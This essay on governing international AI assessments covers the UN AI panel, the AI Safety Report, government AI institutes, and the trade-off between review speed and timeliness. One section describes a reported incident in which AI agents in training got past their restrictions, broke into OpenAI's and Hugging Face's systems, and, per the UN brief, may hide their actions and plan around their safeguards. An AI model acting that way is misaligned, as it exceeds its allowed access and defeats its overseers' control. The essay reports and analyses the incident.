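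The report contains some material that government delegates might have fought over. Its executive summary states that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and that China has 15%. It also warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". Governments removed less pointed figures from the IPCC's mitigation summary in 2014. The UN Panel did not need any government's consent to name countries in the executive summary, which is the part of the report that ministers are most likely to read.

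Even without government delegates, the panel's members faced pressure to compromise. The report represents a "broad consensus", and according to its disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa described it as "the minimum we all agree on". The two descriptions conflict if hers applies to every sentence, though she may have been thinking of the main warnings. An official who wants to rely on a particular sentence cannot tell whether all 40 members support it or only 25. Ressa also said that scientists from so many backgrounds "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation. This is much like an IPCC approval session, except that scientists negotiate instead of delegates.

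Seeking common ground can hide real disputes. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticize the panel's members for smoothing over scientific disagreement, which they have a mandate to document along with consensus. The members did list subjects, such as the effects on labour markets, on which they thought the evidence too weak for firm conclusions. But weak evidence is different from a dispute about what the evidence means. The AI Safety Report dealt better with at least one such dispute, over loss of control. Bengio helped to lead both reports, so the difference may come from having to satisfy 39 colleagues on the UN panel, or just from the panel's lack of time.

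### Who sets the rules

The members of the UN Panel started without rules of procedure, and nobody can overrule them. Judges, by contrast, work under published procedures, give written reasons and can be overturned on appeal. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on a full set of operating principles for the Panel, so they adopted a vague resolution without even specifying how the members should write their rules. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and reach decisions. Oweke writes that the UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must both make the rules and apply them.

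After the vote in February, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. In July, Tucker and colleagues found no explanation of how the members decide when they disagree, what counts as a consensus, or how they treat a minority view. Dignum, one of those colleagues, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so this criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea. The members do not appear to have published any rules of procedure since then.

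A plenary would have settled the matter in public, but it might have taken a long time. Governments needed seven months to agree on a four-page resolution that left the hardest procedural questions open. If they had also had to negotiate rules for evidence and dissent, the panel's members would probably have had nothing to present in Geneva. Any government that preferred no report could also have caused delays, as some have with the IPCC's timetable.

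The members could avoid this by writing the rules themselves. In a page or two, they could state how many members must support a finding and promise a footnote to anyone who dissents. The co-chairs could take questions about the rules at one of their sessions with the Assembly. Readers who distrust the members would have written rules to check, and governments would still have no power over the findings.

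UN staff could also influence the panel. According to Oweke, governments wanted them to provide only administrative and logistical help, partly because UN agencies compete for money and mandates in digital policy. He adds that governments were unwilling to give the job to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on an existing working group of several agencies. The office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The three people who helped with drafting and editing also answer to the members on content. Tucker and colleagues still want a clear firewall because the office has its own policy mandate.

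At the launch, Guterres introduced the report by telling governments "do not wait", then left the co-chairs to answer questions without him, out of respect for their independence. A government that already suspects the UN of wanting to regulate AI may still doubt that the panel is independent.

### Who can correct it, and who can disown it

Under resolution 79/325, a government can only give the co-chairs its views at a session of the full General Assembly, whereas an IPCC delegate can delay a disputed sentence. Bengio and Ressa met the Assembly on 19 June, 12 days before publication, when most of the text had presumably been written. Bengio said that many member states asked about the AI gap between countries, the concentration of power and their own sovereignty. The report discusses such subjects at length, but without published comments and replies, outsiders cannot tell whether the session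 changed the report.

Mistakes may also surface after publication. The members of the UN Panel have promised to update their report as the field changes, which is a good start, but they do not seem to have set up a procedure like the IPCC's for investigating possible errors. A ministry that reports an error to the secretariat may therefore not get an answer.

Any government can disown a finding with almost no consequences. According to its disclaimer, the report represents the views of neither the UN nor any government. The 117 governments that voted for the list accepted the authors but not anything they would later write, and the United States has not accepted even the authors. Still, the vote was a stronger endorsement than most of the 117 gave the AI Safety Report, and a minister who voted for the authors would lose some credibility by calling them unqualified.

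Governments cannot approve or reject individual sentences in the UN Panel's reports, but the resolution allows the Assembly to decide in 2027 whether the panel's terms of reference should continue, as part of a wider review of the UN's digital agreements. By then the panel should have published one full annual report, which is scheduled for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Members' terms end in February 2029, and the resolution does not specify whether they can serve again. Members who hope for a second term have some reason not to offend the Secretary-General, who recommends candidates, or the majority that approves them.

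The members are therefore better protected from a single government than from a large group of them. The United States could not stop their appointment, and no country can delete a finding on its own. But the developing countries that lost the argument over a plenary hold well over half of the Assembly's 193 votes, enough to end the panel or ask for a plenary again if they decide that the reports do not answer their questions.

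## Dividing the work among several bodies, including government AI institutes

The UN Panel's members write for every government. The AI Safety Report covers the evidence on the most advanced models in more depth but leaves most governments out. Some researchers conclude that governments should divide the work among several bodies rather than keep looking for one that can satisfy everyone.

The case for dividing the work rests on the trade-offs between credibility, salience and legitimacy. If two bodies share the work, governments can argue over every sentence in one body's report without affecting the other body's report. A ministry that needs an answer within weeks can ask its own government's AI institute, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether other countries trust the institute.

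Cash and colleagues' central claim is that an assessment needs some minimum of credibility, salience and legitimacy. If that is right, a body that is only credible, or only legitimate, may achieve nothing, which is a problem for dividing the work. Supporters can reply that each body needs that minimum only with its own audience. This works while the audiences act separately, as when a British minister acts on British tests. But governments negotiating a common rule have to accept some of the same facts, so dividing the work depends heavily on someone carrying findings between the bodies that each side trusts.

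### A slow UN process beside a yearly independent report

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make the fullest version of the argument in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. Their paper came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, before the UN Panel existed. They argue that global support requires involving many participants, which slows an assessment, and covering many topics, which makes it less coherent. Scientific rigour favours peer-reviewed research, but much of the newest evidence is companies' private data.

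A report that covers only the risks of advanced AI may frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. According to Pouget and colleagues, these include China, France and many low-income countries. Ireland's nominee objected that the tone of the interim AI Safety Report was "excessively negative". A broader report might win these countries over, but Britain and the United States could then complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

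Pouget and colleagues would give these jobs to two bodies. The UN would run a multi-year process like the IPCC's, covering benefits as well as risks. They accept that this would be slow and less independent, but they think the negotiation is valuable in itself because the officials who take part will meet again in other talks. A separate body would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control its text, and policymakers might only endorse the list of questions. This report would succeed the British-led one but have a permanent home, long-term funding and more countries involved.

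Three possible hosts for the yearly report were compared: the network of AI institutes, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the International Science Council (a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations).

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
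| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Pouget and colleagues call these ratings initial indications and do not name a best option. The institutes' network gets both its best and worst ratings largely because it was a small group of members on friendly terms. They were unlikely to fall out, but the group left out most of the world.

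The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input to its own work, and the two bodies could share some advisers, experts or staff. Pouget and colleagues also warn against tying the two bodies together too closely. A delay at the UN might hold up the yearly report, and its authors might feel pressure to match the UN's findings. If the UN relied only on the yearly report for advanced AI, governments that had no part in that report might reject the UN's report too. A good report can also have influence without any formal link. Their example is the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and the UN later used.

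They concede that if governments could manage only one process, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most workable.

### Dividing the work inside one panel

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed separating the same jobs within the UN by having scientists and governments work in different parts of one panel. They revised the proposal in April 2025 to respond to the first draft of the UN resolution. Robert Trager had also worked on the 2024 paper.

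Four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each would cover capabilities and risks, effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Above them, a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would combine the groups' findings into a yearly report that included all credible positions. A council of 40 governments, which the General Assembly would elect for three years, would approve the experts and then the report. Companies and civil society groups would have their own advisory councils.

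Any member of the government council could add a dissenting footnote, and two thirds of the members (27 on a council of 40) could change the wording over the experts' objections. Unlike at the IPCC, a single government could not hold up a sentence, though 14 governments on a council of that size could together refuse to approve the whole report.

A serious drawback of the rule is that 27 governments could insist on wording that the evidence does not support, whereas IPCC authors can refuse it. As a partial safeguard, Morse and colleagues would have the working groups publish their own reports as preliminary drafts before the council voted. This would probably embarrass governments that had changed a finding without a good reason, but only if journalists or researchers compared the drafts with the governments' version.

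### A scientific conference as the place to reach agreement

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, divides the work by task. Universities, companies and others generate evidence, and he considers the AI Safety Report the best available synthesis of it. But nobody organises the process of building consensus among AI researchers. He proposes that NeurIPS, an annual research conference with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, should do this.

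He suggests starting with cheap pilots. A standing working group would continue discussions between conferences, and a special track would invite papers that survey researchers' opinions or explain why studies conflict. The conference could also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after it. His sample questions are narrow, such as which tests of AI models are valid, and whether laws should cover models based on the computing power used to train them.

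Surveys of this kind could show how many researchers hold each view, which the AI Safety Report mostly leaves open. But AI companies employ many of the people who attend NeurIPS and provide much of its funding. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. It could also publish company employees' answers separately. The larger limitation is that the plan gives governments no role, so a minister would have no more reason to accept the result than to accept any other statement by scientists.

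### Which parts governments adopted

As the 2024 proposal suggested, there are now two assessments, a broad one from the UN and a narrower yearly report on advanced AI. Governments did not follow the proposal in most other respects. The UN Panel reports every year instead of every few years, and governments do not approve its text. It looks more like the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, whose members the General Assembly also appoints, than like the IPCC.

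Pouget and colleagues thought that committee would work less well as a model for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards, while AI changes quickly and involves both money and security. They also warned that a UN process led only by scientists might dilute the material on risk and still fail to win governments' support. That support is incomplete, since the United States voted against the UN Panel. The warning about dilution looks less accurate so far, because the Panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control.

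As a result, AI has two yearly reports that scientists control, but no slower assessment that governments negotiate. The yearly report on advanced AI still lacks the permanent home that Pouget and colleagues wanted.

More of the 2025 proposal resembles the final UN resolution. In both, the Secretary-General puts forward a list of experts, governments approve it, and the yearly report feeds into the Global Dialogue. These similarities are hard to attribute to the proposal, because the yearly report and its presentation to the Dialogue were already in the draft that Morse and colleagues were revising. Governments left out the council and its votes on wording. They also require members to disclose their interests, whereas Morse and colleagues would have barred people with current industry ties from the main committee. NeurIPS does not appear to have set up the working group or the surveys that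 Bommasani proposed.

### What AI institutes add

Both AI assessments depend on tests that others have run. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to run such tests for the government. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency.

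The AI Security Institute, a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, studies what advanced AI can do and how to reduce the risks. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the institute tests the most powerful models before their release and that the October 2026 budget includes an extra £120 million for it. One of the institute's studies compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

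An official can use that finding directly. If a closed model shows a worrying skill today, hospitals and power companies may have about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar skill. A panel that reviews existing research could report the same figure, but only after someone had measured it.

Institute staff can also reach ministers quickly. On 29 November 2026, the British institute's two directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and the next day he read parts of it aloud to a parliamentary committee. According to the transcript published by a committee member (Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), the directors warn that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain".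 The institute also considers current safety methods to have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The same day, Burnham announced four principles for an international agreement and a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Few scientific advisers are so closely involved in a decision, but the letter was not the only cause. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and he told the committee that conversations with AI companies and other leaders had also influenced him.

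### Why other countries may not accept the results

The institute's technical reputation extends beyond Britain. Fischer-Nielsen (2026) introduced the letter to Danish readers under the headline *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* ("They know the most about AI safety in the world"). One newspaper in a friendly country is weak evidence, but it suggests that foreigners can find the institute's work credible without having a part in it.

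Legitimacy is harder to establish abroad. British ministers fund the institute and can decide what they want it to study, and the same government will host the G20 talks where its standards may come up. Both open-weight models in the hacking comparison come from Chinese companies, so a Chinese official could accept every measurement and still ask why a British ministry should choose which models to compare. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that cannot run their own tests but would not let them decide what the institute studies or how it describes the results.

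The American center shows how much a government institute depends on the government of the day. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's head took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the center still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). These changes may have made its work more useful to the White House, but they have made the center less credible to everyone else, because outsiders cannot check unpublished tests.

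The Trump administration has also made some of the testing secret. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers who take part give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggests that government-funded research centres assess the standards independently. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the wider framework for voluntary testing, which the White House finalized in August, was still not public in September.

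There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same. But international assessments can use only evidence that can be read and cited. If the best evidence about American models stays classified, the UN Panel and the AI Safety Report will have to rely on older or weaker evidence, and American officials will be able to say that the reports are out of date.

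### Access that depends on companies

To test a model before release, an institute needs the developer's cooperation. In Britain, that cooperation is still largely voluntary. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the British institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In the United States, the White House announced an accord with the industry in September 2026, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

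A company that gives testers access to an unreleased model can ask them to protect its trade secrets, which may include information that other governments want. It can also offer less access next time if it dislikes what the testers publish, so they have a reason to be careful even when nobody has asked them to remove anything.

Independent evaluators face the same problem. At the November hearing, Byrne said that Anthropic had redacted much of what one evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. He did not give details. A company can have legitimate reasons to redact a report, but readers cannot tell whether the missing passages would have changed the report's conclusion.

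A law requiring access would reduce this dependence, though it might also change what companies volunteer. An engineer may speak more freely to a research partner than to an inspector who can fine her employer. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A separate regulator could require access while the institute ran the tests, which would keep the roles of research partner and inspector apart.

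Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could collect private data from many companies, remove identifying details, and pass the rest to scientists. They think AI institutes are well placed to do this. The approach could work for questions such as how often safeguards fail across the industry, but it would work less well for a dangerous capability that only one company's model has, because people could guess which company it was.

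### The network of institutes

If several countries ran the same tests, nobody would have to rely on one government's word for the results. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* includes the mission statement, in which the members promised to work towards a common technical understanding of AI risks.

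Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already led a first joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages. The main lesson was that small differences in method could change the results, even when cooperating institutes tested the same model. Two institutes that disagree about a model may therefore only have tested it differently, and a single institute's figure deserves less confidence than its precision suggests.

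In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had done. As the new name suggests, the network can offer comparable measurements to an international assessment. Its membership remains a problem, since China was not among the founders and Kenya was the only African country that was.

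The network could gain a wider audience by supplying evidence to the UN Panel. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes how national bodies could assess AI risks at home using a common method and send the results to the UN Panel to combine. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks in a similar way. Governments would contribute evidence without editing the conclusions. But many countries have no institute to do the work, and national reports can be late or poor. The joint test suggests that even the best-equipped countries would need to agree on methods in some detail before anyone could compare their results.

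### Whether several bodies check one another

A second assessment can expose a mistake in the first only if its authors examined the question independently. The AI assessments overlap in people and evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and Bommasani notes that Bengio also sits on the advisory board of NeurIPS. The British institute runs some of the tests that the AI Safety Report cites and employs most of the staff who manage the report's review.

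Suppose a minister reads the same warning in the AI Safety Report, a UN thematic brief and a letter from the British institute. If all three rely on one set of British tests, and the same scientist led two of the groups, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears, because they did not reach their conclusions independently.

Some overlap in experts is hard to avoid because few people know the field well, and it has advantages. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing experts so that each body would know what the other was doing. Bengio, who has a role in both reports, can see where they duplicate or contradict each other. The reports still differ in how they treat disagreement between experts.

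Sharing a leader is riskier than sharing authors. If the two reports disagreed, Bengio could hardly act as a neutral judge between them, and a government that distrusts his views on AI risk has a reason to doubt both. Appointing different chairs would remove this problem with few drawbacks. Both bodies could also publish a short list of their disagreements and the reasons for them, and mark findings that rest on the same tests.

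Governments may also cite whichever body suits them, as they did with competing national assessments of the ozone layer before 1986. Giving each body different subjects should prevent this, because reports on different questions cannot contradict each other. But the subjects already overlap. The UN Panel's first brief is about loss of control, which is also one of the AI Safety Report's main subjects. Both assessments are too new to show whether governments will use one against the other.

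The United States has declined to support either international assessment and has kept its own tests private. A single body probably would not have prevented this, since a government that rejects two assessments could just as easily have rejected one. Having several bodies can limit the damage, however, because the British institute can keep publishing while its American counterpart does not.

The case for having several bodies is strongest where they produce evidence and weakest where each announces what scientists agree on, as both the AI Safety Report and the UN Panel do to some extent. A test result that several institutes obtain separately deserves more trust than one from a single institute. But Bommasani argues that parallel efforts, though often helpful, can harm attempts to reach consensus, because researchers split into groups that each claim to represent the field.

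## Whether a fast assessment can be well reviewed

Each assessment body has to decide how long to spend on review before it publishes. Some people argue that a late assessment of AI is useless because it describes models that companies have already replaced. When the UN Panel's first report came out, Guterres argued that governments and the public would lose influence over AI if it kept advancing before they had agreed on rules (UN News, 2026). The United Nations described the Panel as "designed to move with the technology".

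The opposing view is that nobody will believe a hurried assessment. Outside reviewers need time to find mistakes, and authors need time to fix them and to persuade one another. In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues argue that an IPCC report is valuable partly for the discussions in which hundreds of researchers develop a shared understanding of climate change.

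Both sides are responding to the evidence dilemma, in which governments must either act on weak evidence or risk acting too late. Suppose three early tests suggest that a new open-weight model helps amateurs break into hospital networks. A government that restricts the model now may be acting on a fluke. If it waits a year for records of real attacks, thousands of people will have downloaded the model, and nobody can take it back. Carefully assessing the three tests would help, but only if the government gets the results while it still has a choice.

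The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Some of the responses it lists would produce evidence sooner, for instance by tracking how AI systems behave after their release. An assessment body has less control over how soon evidence appears than over its own delays.

### How old the evidence gets

The UN Panel's July report cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The figures come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds about half the time.

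The report came out on 1 July and used METR's figures as of 8 May, which were nearly two months old at publication. If an official relies on a yearly report with a two-month lag, the evidence will be 14 months old by the time the next edition appears. AI systems could by then complete tasks about 4 times as long as the report indicated if task length doubles every seven months, or about 11 times as long if it doubles every four.

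| Schedule | Greatest age of the evidence | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every six months, two-month lag | 8 months | 1.1–2 | 2–4 times |
| Yearly report, two-month lag | 14 months | 2–3.5 | 4–11 times |
| Yearly report, three-month lag | 15 months | 2.1–3.8 | 4–13 times |
| Six-to-seven-year cycle, ignoring the lag | 72–84 months | 10–21 | More than 1,000 times |

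There is little reason to expect the trend to hold for seven years, so the last row mainly shows that a cycle as long as the IPCC's would not work for this kind of evidence. Comparing the second and third rows is more useful for a yearly report. An extra month of review widens the gap by another 10–19%, while an update halfway through the year cuts it by about 45–65%. Most of the delay comes from the wait between editions, so a yearly report gains little by skipping outside review.

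Recent evidence favours the faster end of the range. METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the doubling time on METR's original chart is four months and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

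The speed of the trend is better established than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertainty in the times humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short. At a four-month doubling time, an error of that size equals about five months of progress.

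Specialists also have trouble keeping up. In January 2026, when the best model could handle tasks of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that this would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, METR had estimated that a new model could handle tasks of around 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

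One measure cannot show how outdated a whole report is, however. The British institute AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an earlier, slower estimate for cybersecurity, in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled roughly every eight months. Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

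Models' test results may also be a poor guide to how they perform in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Other findings go out of date slowly. The UN Panel's report states that AI development reflects only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that will probably still be true next year. An official using an old report should doubt its figures on AI capabilities first, and can rely on much of the rest for longer.

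### Ways to publish sooner

Yearly editions leave time for review and let officials plan around them, but they can be out of date by the time they are published. Gilbert + Tobin's *final report of the ipcc of ai* points out that OpenAI unveiled its o3 model after the text of the first full AI Safety Report was finished in December 2024 and before the report came out in January. The model showed striking advances in abstract reasoning. No review schedule could have prevented this, but a shorter wait for the next update would have left the report out of date for less time.

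Interim updates, like the two that the AI Safety Report issued in late 2025, are the easiest remedy. They cover one or two subjects, so a few specialists can review them thoroughly. But readers then have to work out which of the main report's findings still hold. A short list of superseded findings at the front of each update would mostly solve this.

A thematic brief can respond to a single event while ministers are still discussing it. Timing therefore matters much more than it does for a yearly report, since a brief that is a month late may lose its audience. The choice of subject is also more sensitive, because publishing a brief on one danger signals that it deserves governments' attention now, whereas a long report covers several dangers together.

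Authors revise a living document whenever the evidence changes, as the UN Panel has promised to do with its July report. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) gives the example of a "living systematic map" of studies on climate policy, which climate researchers already maintain. But a minister who cites a sentence needs to be able to find it later, so each version needs a date and the old versions need to stay available. The IPCC could hardly update its summary this way, because governments would have to approve every revision.

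Tiered review would give each claim the kind of checking it needs. Two specialists can compare a test score with its source in a few days. A statement about why AI systems deceive people needs reviewers who disagree with the authors, and they might need a month. The authors could publish the score first and mark the explanation as awaiting review. None of the AI assessments appears to sort its claims this way. The UN Panel comes closest, with its practice of publishing a brief first and revising it later.

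### The first thematic brief

The UN Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its fuller account of the incident the brief examines. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past their restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did this without a person directing the individual steps.

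The Panel was highly responsive in both its choice of subject and its timing. In July it had listed the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for briefs, while leaving room for new issues. It put the incident ahead of all three and released the brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

In its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they can no longer reliably steer, limit or stop it. The Panel says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more concerned that the way companies now train agents can give them goals nobody intended, and can lead them to break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Greater capability can make this worse by helping agents find loopholes. The Panel does not estimate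 how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it warns that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

They also point out that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. They describe how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar risks, for example through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but make no recommendations.

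The brief draws on accounts by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. METR's work let the authors check the companies' accounts, but less than four weeks left other researchers little time to test any of them. The Panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version". At the UN this label normally means that editors have not finished editing the language and layout, so readers cannot tell from it how much scientific review the brief has had. The press release prints most of one Panel member's sentence twice, which suggests some haste.

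Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the choice of case. They asked why the Panel started with this incident and why it treated AI agents as a new kind of risk. In their view, the incident could be a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent.

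Tucker and colleagues object mainly to the framing. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because an agent with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules will take harmful shortcuts. In their view, describing this as misaligned behaviour shifts the blame from the company to the model. The brief explains that words like "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, but elsewhere it says that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues think this treats model-generated text as evidence of a motive.

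The critics also object to the remedy. The brief mentions civil liability, which makes those responsible for unsafe activity pay for some of the harm, but cites difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm. The critics reply that liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives governments grounds to act, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. Finally, they criticize the Panel's opacity, as two of them had done in July.

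The Panel's members do not appear to have replied. They have promised to post updated versions of the brief and list the earlier ones, but the version of 21 September still seems to be current. Publishing first and reviewing later works only if the members then revise the brief, and the critics have given them good reasons to do so.

Longer review would have helped with some of these objections. An editor could have spotted that "willingly" conflicts with the authors' disclaimer, and a reviewer who studies corporate liability might have asked for more space for that option. But two more months of fact-checking would not have settled the disagreement about framing. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had already complained that the July report defines AI without reference to the people who develop it.

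The two readings of the incident are also more compatible than the critics suggest. OpenAI can be responsible for poor security even if its training produced behaviour that it did not intend. The real disagreement is about whether ordinary security and liability will be enough as agents improve. The brief expresses doubt that they will, because future agents may understand their safeguards and plan around them. A reviewed version could set out both positions and the evidence that would favour each, as the AI Safety Report does for disputes about loss of control.

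### Whether AI tools could speed up the review

Assessment bodies could also try to save time by having AI do some of the reading. Al Khourdajie reports that the first IPCC assessment cited about 60% of the climate studies in a large index, while the sixth cited about 15%. Some of the decline may reflect careful selection, but IPCC authors could also be missing important work. AI research is growing quickly too, and its assessors have much less time than the IPCC's.

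AI can help at several stages. Search tools can match papers to a query by meaning, which finds papers that use unfamiliar terms. For screening, experts label a sample of papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns to sort the rest. Other programs group thousands of papers by subject and show where research is missing. According to the UN Panel's July report, AI-assisted screening may have cut workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings. If screening takes 10 of a report's 40 weeks, a 60% cut saves 6 weeks but does not shorten the other 30.

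The remaining weeks go mostly to judgement. In September 2025 Al Khourdajie wrote that these tools could not assess the quality of a study or weigh conflicting results. Models have improved a great deal since then, but more recent tests suggest that judgement is still a weak point. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

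AI may be more useful for checking a draft than for writing one. ErnestScribbler used AI to write nearly all the code for the reanalysis of METR's figures. Reviewers could also use it to recalculate the numbers in a draft, or compare each citation with its source, much faster than they can now. Someone would still have to act on what they found. Reviewers questioned the IPCC's claim about Himalayan glaciers before publication, but the authors left it in.

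Using AI to read papers faster may also reduce trust in the assessment. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) describes futures that differ in how much people trust AI and how much of the work it does. In one, authors know that AI could help them handle an overwhelming number of papers but fear that using it would damage the report's credibility. In another, critics run the report through AI detection tools to discredit it. These are thought experiments, so they show what could go wrong but not how likely it is.

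Refusing to use AI has risks too. Authors in developing countries may find even basic help with translation and writing transformative, so a ban could look like a way for richer countries to keep control. Outsiders will use the tools whatever the IPCC decides. Buck and colleagues expect that, if people come to trust AI more than human experts, groups with an agenda could produce "shadow versions" of a report from the same literature and accuse the IPCC of ignoring better evidence. An assessment body could answer that accusation more easily if it had kept a record of which papers it excluded and why.

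The IPCC's member governments would have to agree by consensus on any comprehensive AI policy, which could take a long time. Al Khourdajie describes two roles the IPCC could adopt. As a "producer", it would build and check its own tools. As an "assessor", it would only judge AI-assisted analyses that other researchers had published. The assessor role is closer to what IPCC authors already do and avoids the cost of building tools, but they would have to wait for others to publish such analyses.

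The AI assessments can decide sooner because their scientists do not need governments' consent. They also have a conflict of interest that climate scientists do not. If the UN Panel used an OpenAI model to sort the evidence on the Hugging Face incident, readers could reasonably ask whether the results were biased in OpenAI's favour. The Panel's members could run the same search with models from two rival companies and have people read a random sample of the papers each model excluded. This would add a few days, and the Panel could publish the results for its critics to check.

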